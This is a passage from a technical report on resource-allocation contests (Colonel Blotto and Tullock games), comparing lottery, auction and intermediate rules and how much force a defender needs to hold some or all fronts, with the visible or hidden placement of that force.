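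The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that the strategies remain best replies from any point in the game, even after a player has departed from them. Suppose the attacker sends 10 units to the first front instead of one. Its chance of winning there rises from one in six to two in three, but it then has only 90 units for the other 99 fronts, where the defender has 495. Its chance on each of those falls from 0.167 to 0.154, so it wins 15.9 fronts on average instead of 16.7. Spending less than one unit on the first front also lowers the average.

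The result holds for any number of players, and it still holds if a player's budget changes unexpectedly, provided that everyone learns of the change before the next fight. Anbarci and colleagues state it for every positive r, but their proof for the general case shows only that marginal returns are equal, which is enough to establish the result when r is at most 1. They leave open whether other equilibria exist.

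Their model also assumes that players use up whatever they send to a front. In 2013, Sela and Erez studied a two-player version in which the fronts are equally valuable and part of the force can survive a fight. They found an equilibrium where spending never rises from one front to the next.

Early wins and losses don't affect later spending in Anbarci and colleagues' game, because each front adds its own value to the total whatever happens on the others. Friedman's proof relies on the same feature of the count objective. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) shows that, when r is at most 1, the sides still divide their spending evenly across identical fronts under some other objectives, namely a class of prizes that depend on how many fronts a side wins. The sides may then randomise their total spending.

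## What happens between the two rules?

Friedman's proportional plan depends on diminishing returns, which are guaranteed only when the steepness r is at most 1. When r is above 1, each of the first few units sent to a front adds more than the one before, and returns diminish only after that. An attacker may then gain by concentrating its force, even if the defender spreads its own evenly.

The table shows this for r = 2 on a front where the defender has 5 units.

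| Attacker's units | Chance of winning | Chance per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.265 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.662 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.941 | 0.047 |

The third unit adds more than any other, about 0.127. But an attacker with many fronts to choose from wants the most from its whole budget, so the last column matters more. That column peaks at 5 units, so an attacker with 100 units should send 5 to each of 20 fronts, which wins 10 on average. Sending one unit to each of 100 fronts would win only 3.8.

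### The attacker's best reply to an even defence

The same reasoning gives a formula for any r above 1. The calculation is worked out here from the definition of the rule, not taken from a paper. Let d = D/n be the defender's force on each front. An attacker who sends a units to a front gets, per unit,

a^(r−1) / (a^r + d^r).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a^r = (r − 1)d^r, so the best amount to send is

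a = (r − 1)^(1/r) × d.

The attacker's chance on a front it strikes is then (r − 1)/r. Its budget covers A/a fronts, which is n / (R(r − 1)^(1/r)). Multiplying the two gives the share of all n fronts that it takes on average:

g(r) / R, where g(r) = (r − 1)^((r−1)/r) / r.

No attack can do better, because no unit can earn more than the peak rate.

The formula applies when R is above (r − 1)^(−1/r), so that the attacker's budget runs out before it has put the best amount on every front. If R is lower, the attacker can put at least that amount on every front. Returns diminish beyond that amount, so the attacker should spread its budget evenly, and its share is 1/(R^r + 1), as it is for r up to 1.

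The threshold falls quickly as r rises. It is about 95 at r = 1.01, 8.1 at r = 1.1, 3.8 at r = 1.2 and 1 at r = 2. So for any r above 1, a weak enough attacker should concentrate. At R = 5, concentrating becomes the better choice when r reaches about 1.16.

In the running example, the attacker's best replies are as follows.

| r | Fronts struck | Units on each | Chance on each | Fronts taken | Fronts taken by an even attack |
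| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.31 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 1.2 | 76 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 3.8 |

A steeper rule makes concentration more useful to the attacker, but it doesn't make the attacker better off. As r rises from 1 to 2, an attacker who spreads units evenly loses more than three quarters of their winnings, because 1 unit has almost no chance against 5 at r = 2. Concentrating recovers about half of that loss. At r = 1.2, concentrating adds less than a tenth of a front, so ignoring the option makes little difference.

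The attacker can only strike a whole number of fronts, so g(r)/R is an upper bound. At r = 1.5 the ideal number is 31.7, and striking 32 instead lowers the average number of fronts won by less than a thousandth. Rounding matters more when the attacker has only enough units to strike one or two fronts. With 8 units at r = 2, the ideal is 1.6 fronts, and the best whole-number choice is 4 units on each of two fronts, which wins 0.78 fronts on average instead of 0.80.

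### Is the even defence a good reply in turn?

Suppose the attacker picks its fronts at random, and the defender knows how many it will strike and with how much force, but not which ones.

The defender's chance of holding a front follows the same kind of curve as the attacker's chance of taking one. Its return per unit peaks at (r − 1)^(1/r) times the force it faces. The attacker sends (r − 1)^(1/r) × d, so the peak comes at

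(r − 1)^(2/r) × d.

For r between 1 and 2, the peak is at no more than d, the amount that an even defence puts on every front. At r = 1.5, for example, the peak is at about 2 units and d is 5. Because d is at or past the peak, the tangent to the curve at d never falls below the curve. So no uneven defence with the same average can do better, and the even defence is a best reply.

So for r between 1 and 2, and R above the threshold, the game has an equilibrium in which the defender spreads its resources evenly and openly while the attacker hides where it will strike. Only the attacker needs to randomise in this equilibrium, whereas both sides must under the auction rule and neither needs to under the lottery rule.

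Rounding can make this result fail near r = 2. At r = 2, an attacker with 6 units does best against an even defence by putting all 6 on one front. The defender's peak is then at 6 units instead of 5, so spreading evenly is not quite its best reply.

### Published results on fixed plans

Xu and Zhou (2018) proved in *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* that an equilibrium in fixed plans always exists if r is at most 1 on every front, for any budgets and front values. They also constructed games where r exceeds 1 on just one front and no such equilibrium exists.

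A single steep front can keep the two sides from settling on an allocation, because a side may do best by sending either a lot or nothing. If the attacker abandons that front, the defender needs only a token force there. The attacker can then take it with a small force, so the defender has to return in strength, and the attacker leaves again.

These examples show where the guarantee ends, but some games with r above 1 still have equilibria in fixed plans. By the calculation above, an even attack and an even defence are best replies to each other when R is below the threshold and r is at most 2. The running example has an equilibrium in fixed plans until r reaches about 1.16, and a game with equal budgets has one until r = 2.

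An equilibrium can exist without being unique. Li and Zheng (2022), in *Pure strategy Nash Equilibrium in 2-contestant generalized lottery Colonel Blotto games*, studied games where r differs between fronts and each side may be more effective on some fronts than on others. Liu and colleagues report that Li and Zheng found sufficient conditions for the equilibrium in fixed plans to be unique.

The limit of r = 1 also depends on the objective and on how the sides pay for their force. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) let each side buy as much force as it likes at a cost, with prizes that may depend on who wins a majority of the fronts. In their model with n fronts, an equilibrium in fixed plans is guaranteed only up to r = 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three fronts and 0.02 for 99. For any larger r, the majority contest has no such equilibrium if the sides are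 unequal enough.

### Why the defender must hide its plan above r = 2

Above r = 2, the defender's peak is higher than the amount it can put on every front. At r = 3, the attacker's best reply to 5 units everywhere is to strike about 16 fronts with 6.3 units each, which wins 10.6 of them on average. A defender who expected this could put 7.9 units on each of 63 fronts, leave almost nothing on the other 37, and reduce its losses to about 9.2. But if the attacker knew which 37 fronts were weak, it could win those instead, so the defender has to randomise too.

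The defender could use the uniform draws from Roberson's solution for the auction rule, which give each front between 0 and 10 units. The table compares these draws with an even defence. Each entry is the average number of fronts lost to an attacker who knows the defender's method and makes the best reply.

| r | 5 units on every front | Uniform draws from 0 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7 | 24.0 |
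| 2 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Auction rule | 19 | 10 |

Randomising this widely works badly when r is low. Some fronts get very few units, and an attacker who sends one unit everywhere has a good chance of winning those. The fronts with 9 or 10 units don't make up for this, because the extra units there add little. As r grows, a single unit becomes useless against all but the smallest draws, while a fixed defence becomes easier to beat by sending more units. Uniform draws become the better choice somewhere between r = 3 and r = 5.

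The even defence does best at r = 2 and loses more fronts as r moves away from 2 in either direction. The formula for g gives the same result at r and at r/(r − 1), so the even defence loses as many fronts at r = 3 as at r = 1.5. As r becomes very large, g(r) approaches 1 and the attacker's share approaches 1/R, or 20 fronts, compared with 19 under the auction rule itself, where a twentieth strike would produce only ties.

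Vu and colleagues proved a general result about the right-hand column. They studied "independently uniform strategies", in which each side draws an amount for each front separately, then scales the draws to fit its budget. These strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which a side can gain only a small fraction of the total value by switching to another plan. The possible gain shrinks as the number of fronts grows and the rule on each front approaches the auction rule.

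Their proof covers unequal budgets and fronts that the two sides value differently, a case with no known general formula for the exact equilibrium. But the proof is mainly useful when r is large. At r = 2, the uniform draws lose almost 50% more fronts than an even defence.

### Steep rules on a single front

Economists have studied steep rules mostly in contests over one prize, where each side pays for whatever it spends. If the prize is worth 1 to both sides, a side that spends x against y gets, on average,

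x^r / (x^r + y^r) − x.

*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) summarises the known results for this game. With a prize of 1 and r up to 2, there is an equilibrium in which each side spends r/4 and has an even chance of winning. Under the lottery rule (r = 1), each side spends a quarter of the prize and nets a quarter on average. At r = 2, each spends half the prize and nets nothing on average. At r = 3, each side would spend 0.75 under the same formula for an even chance at the prize. Either would do better by spending nothing, so the equilibrium in fixed amounts no longer exists.

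Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in 1994 that, for r above 2, there is an equilibrium in which both sides randomise their spending in the same way. Their combined spending averages the full value of the prize, so each side nets zero on average, as under the auction rule. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended this result to sides that value the prize differently, for a broad class of rules. In their equilibrium, each side's average spending, chance of winning and average net result can all match those under the auction rule.

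The amounts that each side spends are quite different, though. Under the auction rule, two equal sides choose at random from a continuous range. Ewerhart proved that for every finite r above 2, they choose instead from an infinite list of separate amounts that approach zero. At r = 3, a side spends about 0.60 of the prize 79% of the time, 0.14 of it 14% of the time, 0.05 of it 4% of the time, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. An amount between 0.14 and 0.60 is a poor choice because it is too small to compete with 0.60 and larger than it needs to be against 0.14 or less. Ewerhart describes this as the disadvantage of being "halfhearted".

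As r grows, the amounts cover a wider range, with smaller gaps between them. At r = 10 the largest is 0.84, used 31% of the time. A later paper, *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024), proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

### From one front to a fixed budget

These results concern sides that can commit as much force as they think worthwhile, whereas the sides in an allocation game have fixed budgets. Kovenock and Roberson show that, under the auction rule and for most budgets, the distribution of force on each front is the same as in a separate auction with suitably chosen values. In the running example, those values would be 10 units of force to the attacker and 50 to the defender.

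Their survey leaves the corresponding question for r above 2 as an extension, and cites results in that range only for single contests. A short calculation, again done for this report, answers most of the question.

Roberson's uniform defence works because x units sent against it win with a chance of at most x/10, so 100 units can't win more than 10 fronts on average. The distribution of spending in the single-prize contest has the same property once it is rescaled. Each side nets zero in that contest and can't do better, so spending x wins with a chance of at most x. The average amount spent is one half. If the defender multiplies the amounts by 10, they average 5 units, and x units sent against them again win with a chance of at most x/10.

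The attacker can use the same distribution on a fifth of the fronts and leave the rest empty. This guarantees it 10 fronts, by the argument used for Roberson's solution. For every r above 2, the value in the expected-budget version is therefore the same as under the auction rule, and the attacker's share is 1/(2R).

With fixed budgets, the defender's draws must also add up to no more than 500 units every time. Under the auction rule, the defender could pair a front that got u units with one that got 10 − u. This pairing doesn't work when the defender draws from a list of separate amounts, because 10 − u will generally not be on the list.

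The defender can come close, however, by cutting the distribution into 100 equally likely slices, ordered from the smallest amounts to the largest. It picks one position at random, takes the amount at that same position within every slice, and assigns these amounts to the fronts at random. Each front still has the right distribution, and the total can exceed its average by no more than the largest amount, which is under 10 units. Dividing every amount by 1.02 then keeps the total within 500. The attacker can win at most 10.2 fronts, 2% more than before.

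The attacker can do the same with 20 slices on 20 randomly chosen fronts, though it has to shrink its amounts by a larger proportion, to an average of about 4.5 units. This strategy guarantees it 9 fronts. So with fixed budgets and any r above 2, the value of the running example lies between 9 and 10.2 fronts lost, but the calculation doesn't show that it is exactly 10. The gap between these bounds closes as the number of fronts grows with R held constant.

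In the running example, nearly all the effect of steepness on the result comes below r = 2. Moving from r = 1 to r = 2 saves the defender 6.7 fronts, while moving from r = 2 to the auction rule changes its losses by about one front at most. But if the defender kept 5 units on every front as the rule grew steeper, its losses would almost double.

### Very weak attackers

The match with the auction rule fails when the attacker has fewer units in total than the defender averages per front. An attacker with 4 units against 500 wins nothing under the auction rule but still has some chance under any finite r.

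| Rule | Fronts taken on average with 4 units |
| --- | --- |
| Lottery rule (r = 1) | 0.79 |
| r = 2 | 0.39 |
| r = 10 | 0.10 |
| Auction rule | 0 |

Under the lottery rule, this attacker spreads its 4 units over all 100 fronts. At r = 2 and r = 10, it puts all 4 on one front chosen at random, and the even defence is still the best reply. A larger defence would lower these numbers, but no finite budget would bring them to zero.

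## How large an advantage does the defender need under each rule?

Under the count objective, a defender can pick a target share of the fronts, s, and ask what R would let it hold that share on average. The solutions for the two rules give the answer when solved for R. Under the auction rule the defender's share is 1 − 1/(2R), so for any target of at least one half it needs

R = 1 / (2(1 − s)).

Under the lottery rule its share is R/(R + 1), so it needs

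R = s / (1 − s).

| Target share | R needed, auction rule | R needed, lottery rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 95% | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |

Against an attacker with 100 units, holding 90 of 100 equal fronts therefore takes 500 units under the auction rule and 900 under the lottery rule. The lottery rule always requires 2s times as many units, which is close to double when the target is high. This is because each attacking unit wins n/(2D) of a front on average under the auction rule and n/(D + A) under the lottery rule. When D is much larger than A, the lottery figure is nearly twice the auction figure.

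The rules look more alike when we compare the defender's shares at a fixed R. The defender's share is at most 8.6 percentage points higher under the auction rule than under the lottery rule, and the gap is widest when R is about 2.4. Under both rules, though, the defender needs much more force to gain the last few points, because halving the losses takes about twice the force each time.

### Targets close to 100%

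With fixed budgets, the auction formula holds only while R is at most n/2. When R equals n/2, the defender loses one front on average, however many there are. The formula therefore covers targets up to 99% with 100 fronts and up to 90% with ten.

For higher targets, the solution in Roberson's correction applies. If L is the average number of fronts that the defender is willing to lose, it needs

R = n(1 − L/2)

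for any L between 2/n and 1. The table uses 100 fronts.

| Fronts lost on average | Auction rule, fixed budgets | Auction rule, expected-budget version | Lottery rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 500 | 999 |
| 0 | just over 100 | impossible | impossible |

When the defender must be nearly certain of success, the advantage it needs varies between the rules by much more than a factor of two, because only the auction rule with fixed budgets lets it reduce its losses to zero.

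With ten fronts under the auction rule, the defender needs an advantage of R = 7.5 to hold 95% of the fronts and slightly more than 10 to hold all of them. Under the lottery rule, holding 95% requires R = 19, regardless of the number of fronts.

### When the defender is the weaker side

If R is below 1, the comparison reverses, and the defender holds a larger share under the lottery rule. Its share there is still R/(1 + R). Under the auction rule, the defender is now the side that has to leave fronts empty, and its share is R/2.

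A defender with 50 units against 100 holds 25 of 100 fronts under the auction rule and 33.3 under the lottery rule. To hold a tenth of the fronts, it needs a fifth of the attacker's force under the auction rule but only a ninth under the lottery rule. A defender should therefore prefer fronts where luck plays a large part if it expects to be outnumbered, and fronts where luck plays a small part if it has more force than the attacker.

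### A defence that the attacker can see

The figure of R = 5 for holding 90% under the auction rule assumes that the attacker doesn't know how much force is on each front. If the attacker can see the allocation, even the best defence, an even spread, loses nearly n/R fronts, so the defender needs about

R = 1 / (1 − s).

Under the auction rule, a defender whose allocation is visible to the attacker needs an advantage of 10 for a 90% target, 20 for 95% and 100 for 99%. Each figure is twice what a hidden defence needs, and 1 more than the defender needs under the lottery rule. The defender therefore needs less force under the auction rule than under the lottery rule only if it can keep its allocation secret.

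Because the attacker can only take whole fronts, the visible defender does slightly better than this when there are few fronts. With 100 fronts and 100 attacking units, the defender can hold 90 fronts with 910 units. Each front then has 9.1 units, and the attacker would need more than 100 units to take 11 fronts.

The independent uniform draws described earlier can give the defender most of the benefit of hiding. Vu and colleagues proved that these draws guarantee a player nearly the full value of the game when there are many fronts and the two sides agree on what the fronts are worth.

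Real defences usually combine visible and hidden force. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023) model this in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, using the expected-budget version of the game. Their example is a computer system protected by anti-virus software, whose abilities are well known, and by intrusion detectors, whose locations the operator can keep changing. The defender first places some of its force in public, then allocates the rest at the same time as the attacker allocates its own. To win a front, the attacker has to beat the defender's visible and hidden force there combined.

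If all of the defender's force is visible, it holds a share of 1 − 1/R when R is above 1. When R is 1 or less, it holds nothing, because the attacker can outbid it everywhere. *Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games* (Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same model, shows that a defender whose hidden force at least equals the attacker's would need exactly twice as much visible force to do as well.

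A weaker defender would need more than twice as many visible units as hidden ones to hold the same share of fronts. Against 100 attacking units, 50 hidden units hold a quarter of the fronts, and matching that takes about 133 visible units. Ten hidden units hold 5%, which takes about 105 visible units. The ratio grows without limit as the hidden force shrinks, because a visible force of 100 units or fewer holds no fronts.

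### Hiding part of the force

A defender doesn't have to hide everything to get most of the saving. The formula that Paarporn and colleagues derive for mixed forces looks complicated, but it simplifies when the defender's total force is at least equal to the attacker's. If f is the fraction of the defender's force that is visible, the share of the fronts that it loses is

1 / (R × (1 + √(1 − f²))).

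The losses are 1/(2R) when f = 0 and 1/R when f = 1. As f increases from 0 to 1, they rise slowly at first and then quickly.

| Share of force that is visible | Fronts lost of 100 at R = 5 | R needed to hold 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 13.9 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 10.0 |

By showing half its force, the defender loses less than one additional front. Suppose it places 250 of its 500 units in plain view, 2.5 on each front, and uses the other 250 to bring the total on each front to a random amount. With a probability of about 0.27 it adds nothing to a front, and otherwise it picks a total uniformly between 2.5 and 9.33. These totals average 5 units.

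An attacker who sends 2.5 units or fewer to a front wins nothing there. Sending y units, where y is between 2.5 and 9.33, gives a y/9.33 chance of winning the front, so 100 units win at most 10.7 fronts. If all 500 of the defender's units were hidden, the defender's totals on each front would range from 0 to 10, and the attacker would win 10 fronts. The visible units only rule out very low totals, and to make up for that the defender has to lower the top of the range slightly, from 10 to 9.33.

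The defender should spread the visible part in proportion to the fronts' values, or evenly if the values are equal. The defender's result is not a concave function of the placement, so a placement that beats its near neighbours might still not be the best. Chandan and colleagues proved that the proportional placement is best by showing that shifting towards it from any other placement never makes the defender worse off.

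These results also hold approximately for fixed budgets. Paarporn and Marden describe an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria with visible force in both versions of the game. For fixed budgets, its error includes a term that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of fronts.

Visible force may also be cheaper. Suppose a unit of it costs a fraction c of what a hidden unit costs, and let M be the defender's total spending, measured in hidden units. If M is at least the attacker's budget and c is below 1, the best mixture lets the defender hold a share s when

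M / A = c(2 − c) / (2(1 − s)).

When visible force costs half as much as hidden force, the defender can hold 90% of the fronts' total value by spending 3.75 times the attacker's budget. Two thirds of the money goes on visible force and one third on hidden force. Buying only visible or only hidden force would require five times the attacker's budget. According to Paarporn and colleagues, the best mixture always includes some hidden force, however cheap visible force is.

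A defender with less money than the attacker should be more reluctant to buy visible force, because it gains from doing so only if c is below M/A. For example, a defender with half the attacker's budget needs a discount of more than 50%.

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot also place force in public. Paarporn and colleagues also analyse a single-front game in which the attacker sees the defender's visible force and can respond with visible force of its own before the hidden forces meet. If the attacker could buy more visible force than the defender, the defender should buy none.

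### Other degrees of steepness

The requirement depends heavily on the steepness r when r is below 1, and much less above that. For r up to 1, the defender needs

R = (s / (1 − s))^(1/r).

At r = 1/2, the defender needs an advantage of 81 for a 90% target and 9,801 for a 99% target, the squares of the lottery requirements. Halving the losses takes about four times the force.

When r is above 1 and the attacker does best by concentrating, an even defence loses a share g(r)/R, where g is the function derived earlier from the attacker's best reply, so the defender needs R = g(r)/(1 − s). Hiding its allocation helps the defender only when r is above 2, where the R needed for a hidden defence stays at about 1/(2(1 − s)) as r increases.

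| Steepness | R needed to hold 90%, best defence | R needed to hold 90%, visible even defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 (lottery rule) | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Auction rule | 5 | 10 |

The entries of 5 for r = 3, 5 and 10 come from the expected-budget version. With fixed budgets and 100 fronts, drawing from equally likely slices shows that an advantage of 5.1 is enough.

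Whether r is 2 or 20 makes little difference to a defender who can hide its allocation. A defender who cannot hide it does best at r = 2 and needs twice as much force under winner-takes-all. Planning for r = 1 when r is actually 0.5 would be a far more serious error than confusing these higher values of r, because the defender would have only a ninth of the force it needs.

### Whether the force is worth committing

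As under the lottery rule, a defender whose unspent force keeps its value may choose not to commit it all. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, solve this version under the auction rule. As long as the attacker commits its whole budget and the solution for equal fronts applies, the defender commits at most

√(n × v × A / 2),

where v is the value of a front measured in units of force. In the running example, it commits all 500 units only if each front is worth at least 50 units to it. At 16 units a front, it commits about 283 and the attacker takes 17.7 fronts.

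This result and the corresponding one for the lottery rule together show how valuable the fronts must be before a defender would choose to hold a given share of them. In the table, the attacker has an average of 1 unit per front.

| Share held | Value needed per front, auction rule | Value needed per front, lottery rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 100 |
| 95% | 200 | 400 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 10,000 |

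In each row, the lottery rule requires fronts worth exactly twice as much as the winner-takes-all rule does. Under both rules, cutting the losses to a tenth requires fronts worth a hundred times as much, because the defender needs about ten times the force and each extra unit then saves only about a hundredth as much of a front.

### How people's results compare

The experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues described earlier gave one player 200 tokens and the other 120 to divide among eight boxes, so it tests the two share formulas at R = 5/3. The stronger players won 71% of the boxes under the auction rule and 64% under the lottery rule. These shares differed significantly from each other but not from the predictions. By the lottery formula, a stronger player would need 280 tokens instead of 200 to win 70% of the boxes.

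The allocations matched the theory less well than the totals did. Under the auction rule, the weaker players often left boxes empty and the stronger ones usually covered all of them, as predicted. Almost nobody put more than 50 tokens, the top of the predicted range, in a box. But players chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than they would have in a uniform draw, and they were poor at varying their choices.

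In half the sessions, players met a randomly chosen opponent each round. In these sessions, stronger players left the amount in a box unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time, compared with 36% for weaker players. Players also tended to put more into a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect.

Such habits are risky only if the opponent can learn them. A stronger player known to put 25 tokens in every box would lose four of the eight boxes to an opponent who put 30 in each of four. In the other half of the sessions, the same two players met for all 15 rounds under each rule and saw each other's allocations after every round. In these sessions, the stronger players repeated an amount only about 18% of the time and the weaker ones 24%, and the hot box effect disappeared.

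With fixed opponents, players in both roles also won more boxes under the auction rule when they changed their amounts more from round to round, up to a point. With changing opponents, varying the amounts made no detectable difference. Both findings fit the theory's claim that secrecy is valuable under the auction rule, but players chose how much to vary their allocations, so the variation may not have caused the extra wins.

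The experiment tested only one budget ratio, R = 5/3, which is fairly small. The results support the predicted difference between the rules at that ratio, but they don't show whether people could carry out the more lopsided strategies that the theory prescribes at R = 5 or R = 50.

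## What if the outcome turns on one front, or on a majority of them?

With R = 9 under the lottery rule, a defender holds 90 of 100 fronts on average, but its chance of holding all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A defender that must hold every front therefore needs a much larger advantage, and the rule on each front matters more than it did when the objective was the number of fronts held.

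### Holding every front under the lottery rule

If both sides spread fixed budgets evenly, the defender holds each front with probability R/(1 + R). When luck on different fronts is independent, its chance of holding all n is

(R / (1 + R))^n.

In the running example this is (5/6)^100, about 1 in 83 million.

Neither side can improve on an even spread, and logarithms give a short proof. Suppose the defender has d units on every front and the attacker sends a₁ to the first, a₂ to the second, and so on. The chance of holding every front is a product of terms d/(d + aᵢ), so its logarithm is a sum:

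−[ln(1 + a₁/d) + ln(1 + a₂/d) + … + ln(1 + aₙ/d)].

The attacker wants the bracket to be as large as possible. Each term has diminishing returns, so moving force from a heavily attacked front to a lightly attacked one always increases the total, and the best attack spreads force evenly. If the attacker has a units on every front, the logarithm is a sum of terms ln(dᵢ/(dᵢ + a)). These also have diminishing returns, so the best defence spreads force evenly too. Randomising doesn't help either side, since the average result over several allocations can't beat the result of the best one.

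To hold all the fronts with probability s, the defender needs

R = 1 / (s^(−1/n) − 1).

For a 90% chance with 100 fronts, R is 949. Against 100 attacking units, the defender needs 94,900 units, or 949 on every front. R is close to n/(1 − s) when s is high, so doubling the number of fronts roughly doubles R.

If the attacker put everything on one front, the defence would hold with probability R/(R + n), and the defender would need R = 900. Spreading out is the better attack, but only slightly against such a strong defence. With 949 units defending each front, spreading out succeeds 10% of the time and attacking one front succeeds 9.5% of the time, because even the hundredth attacking unit on one front does nearly as much as the first.

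The defender's requirement also depends on luck being independent across fronts. If one common draw decided every front, so that the attacker was lucky everywhere or nowhere, only its best odds on any single front would count. The attacker should then concentrate on one front, and the defender would need 900 instead of 949.

### Holding every front under the auction rule

Under the auction rule with fixed budgets, a defender who wins ties can guarantee holding all 100 fronts at R = 100 by matching the attacker's whole force on each.

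A slightly smaller force is enough for a 90% chance of holding every front. The defender can put 50 units on each of ten fronts picked at random and 100 on each of the other 90, which takes 9,500 units. An attacker with 100 units can't beat a front with 100, and it can beat only one front with 50, because beating two would take more than 100. It has to guess which fronts are weak, so its chance of winning one is at most one in ten.

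In the expected-budget version, Paarporn and Marden report that the defender's chance is 1 − n/(2R) when R is at least n, and R/(2n) otherwise. This is what the defender would get under the count objective if the attacker's budget were n times as large. For a 90% chance with 100 fronts, the defender needs R = 500.

| Chance of holding all 100 fronts | R needed, lottery rule | R enough, auction rule, fixed budgets | R needed, auction rule, expected-budget version |
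| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 144 | 75 | 100 |
| 90% | 949 | 95 | 500 |
| 99% | 9,949 | 99.5 | 5,000 |
| Certainty | impossible | 100 | impossible |

The gap between the last two columns comes from the attacker's ability to save up. At R = 500, the defender has 50,000 units on average. In equilibrium it draws one number between 0 and 1,000 and puts that many units on every front. The attacker does nothing 80% of the time. Otherwise it picks one front at random and sends an amount drawn from the same range. These strikes average 500 units, so its overall spending averages 100. Half of the strikes succeed, so the breach probability is 10%.

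An attacker with a fixed budget could never send more than 100 units, so the larger figure matters only if the attacker can stockpile force between attempts.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, use strategies of the same form for a system that faces several types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. The defender has several resources, each of which may work against more than one type. They find upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance of success, and prove that the bounds are equal when there are two types of attack.

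### Rules between the two

Against a defender who spreads resources evenly, the attacker does best by spreading too, until the steepness r is slightly above 1, and by concentrating after that. If the attacker puts everything on one front, the defence holds with probability 1/(1 + (n/R)^r). A 90% chance of holding therefore requires R = n × 9^(1/r), which is 300 when r = 2 and n = 100.

| Steepness | Best attack on an even defence | R needed for a 90% chance of holding all 100 |
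| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Equal force on every front | about 900,000 |
| 1 (lottery rule) | Equal force on every front | 949 |
| 1.5 | Everything on one front | 433 |
| 2 | Everything on one front | 300 |
| 3 | Everything on one front | 208 |

In the last three rows, the defender can't do better by dividing its force unevenly. The attacker picks its front at random, and the defender's average force per front is in the range of diminishing returns, so moving force from one front to another lowers the average chance of holding.

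Increasing the steepness above r = 2 still matters here, whereas it made almost no difference under the count objective. A defender who needs every front puts more on each one than the attacker has in total, and a steeper rule makes the side with that lead almost certain to win.

In all these figures, each unit of force protects only one front. Kovenock and Roberson's survey also covers "infrastructure" investments, such as a new weapons system, that add the same force to every front. Under the lottery rule, a defender that could get all its protection this way would need 949 units instead of 94,900.

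### When each unit of force has a price

Most published work on the all-must-hold objective puts no budget limit on either side. Each side can buy as much force as it likes at a cost of one per unit, and receives a prize if it succeeds, v_D for the defender and v_A for the attacker.

Kovenock and Roberson solve this game under the auction rule in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2017). If v_D is at least n × v_A, the attacker does not attack with probability 1 − n × v_A/v_D, and otherwise attacks one random target with an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and v_A. The defender draws a single amount from the same range and puts that amount on every target.

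Kovenock and Roberson prove that when losing any target means losing the whole system, the attacker strikes at most one target in every equilibrium. To see why, suppose the attacker sends y to one target and a smaller amount z to another. The defender has the same amount on both, so the second strike can succeed only if the first does. The chance of a breach is y/v_A, which is worth y to the attacker, but the attacker spends y + z. It loses z on average, whereas it would break even with the first strike alone.

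*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies the same kind of conflict under the lottery rule. The attacker sends equal force to every target. If v_D is at least (n − 1) × v_A, the defender also covers every target equally, with v_D/v_A times the attacker's force, and its chance of holding them all is then (v_D/(v_A + v_D))^n. This is the fixed-budget formula with the ratio of the prizes in place of R.

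The attacker behaves differently under the two rules because the uncertainty has a different source. Under the auction rule, the only uncertainty about a strike is how much force the defender has drawn for that front. The defender can draw the same amount for every front, so a second strike adds nothing. Under the lottery rule, chance decides each front independently, and the defender can't control it. A second strike therefore gives the attacker another chance of success, and the first units of force committed to it are the most productive.

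The two rules differ less on when a defence is worthwhile. With 100 targets, the defender's prize must be at least 100 times the attacker's under the auction rule and 99 times under the lottery rule. Below those levels, the defender sometimes leaves every target undefended, and its average net payoff is zero. Clark and Konrad find that, with enough fronts, the defender's average net payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

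Backups can lower the threshold. Kovenock and Roberson's 2017 model includes groups of targets in which the defender needs to keep only one member. Under the auction rule, a group of m such targets counts as 1/m of an essential target. If each of 100 essential targets had one spare, the defender's prize would need to be worth 50 times the attacker's instead of 100 times.

### An experiment with four targets

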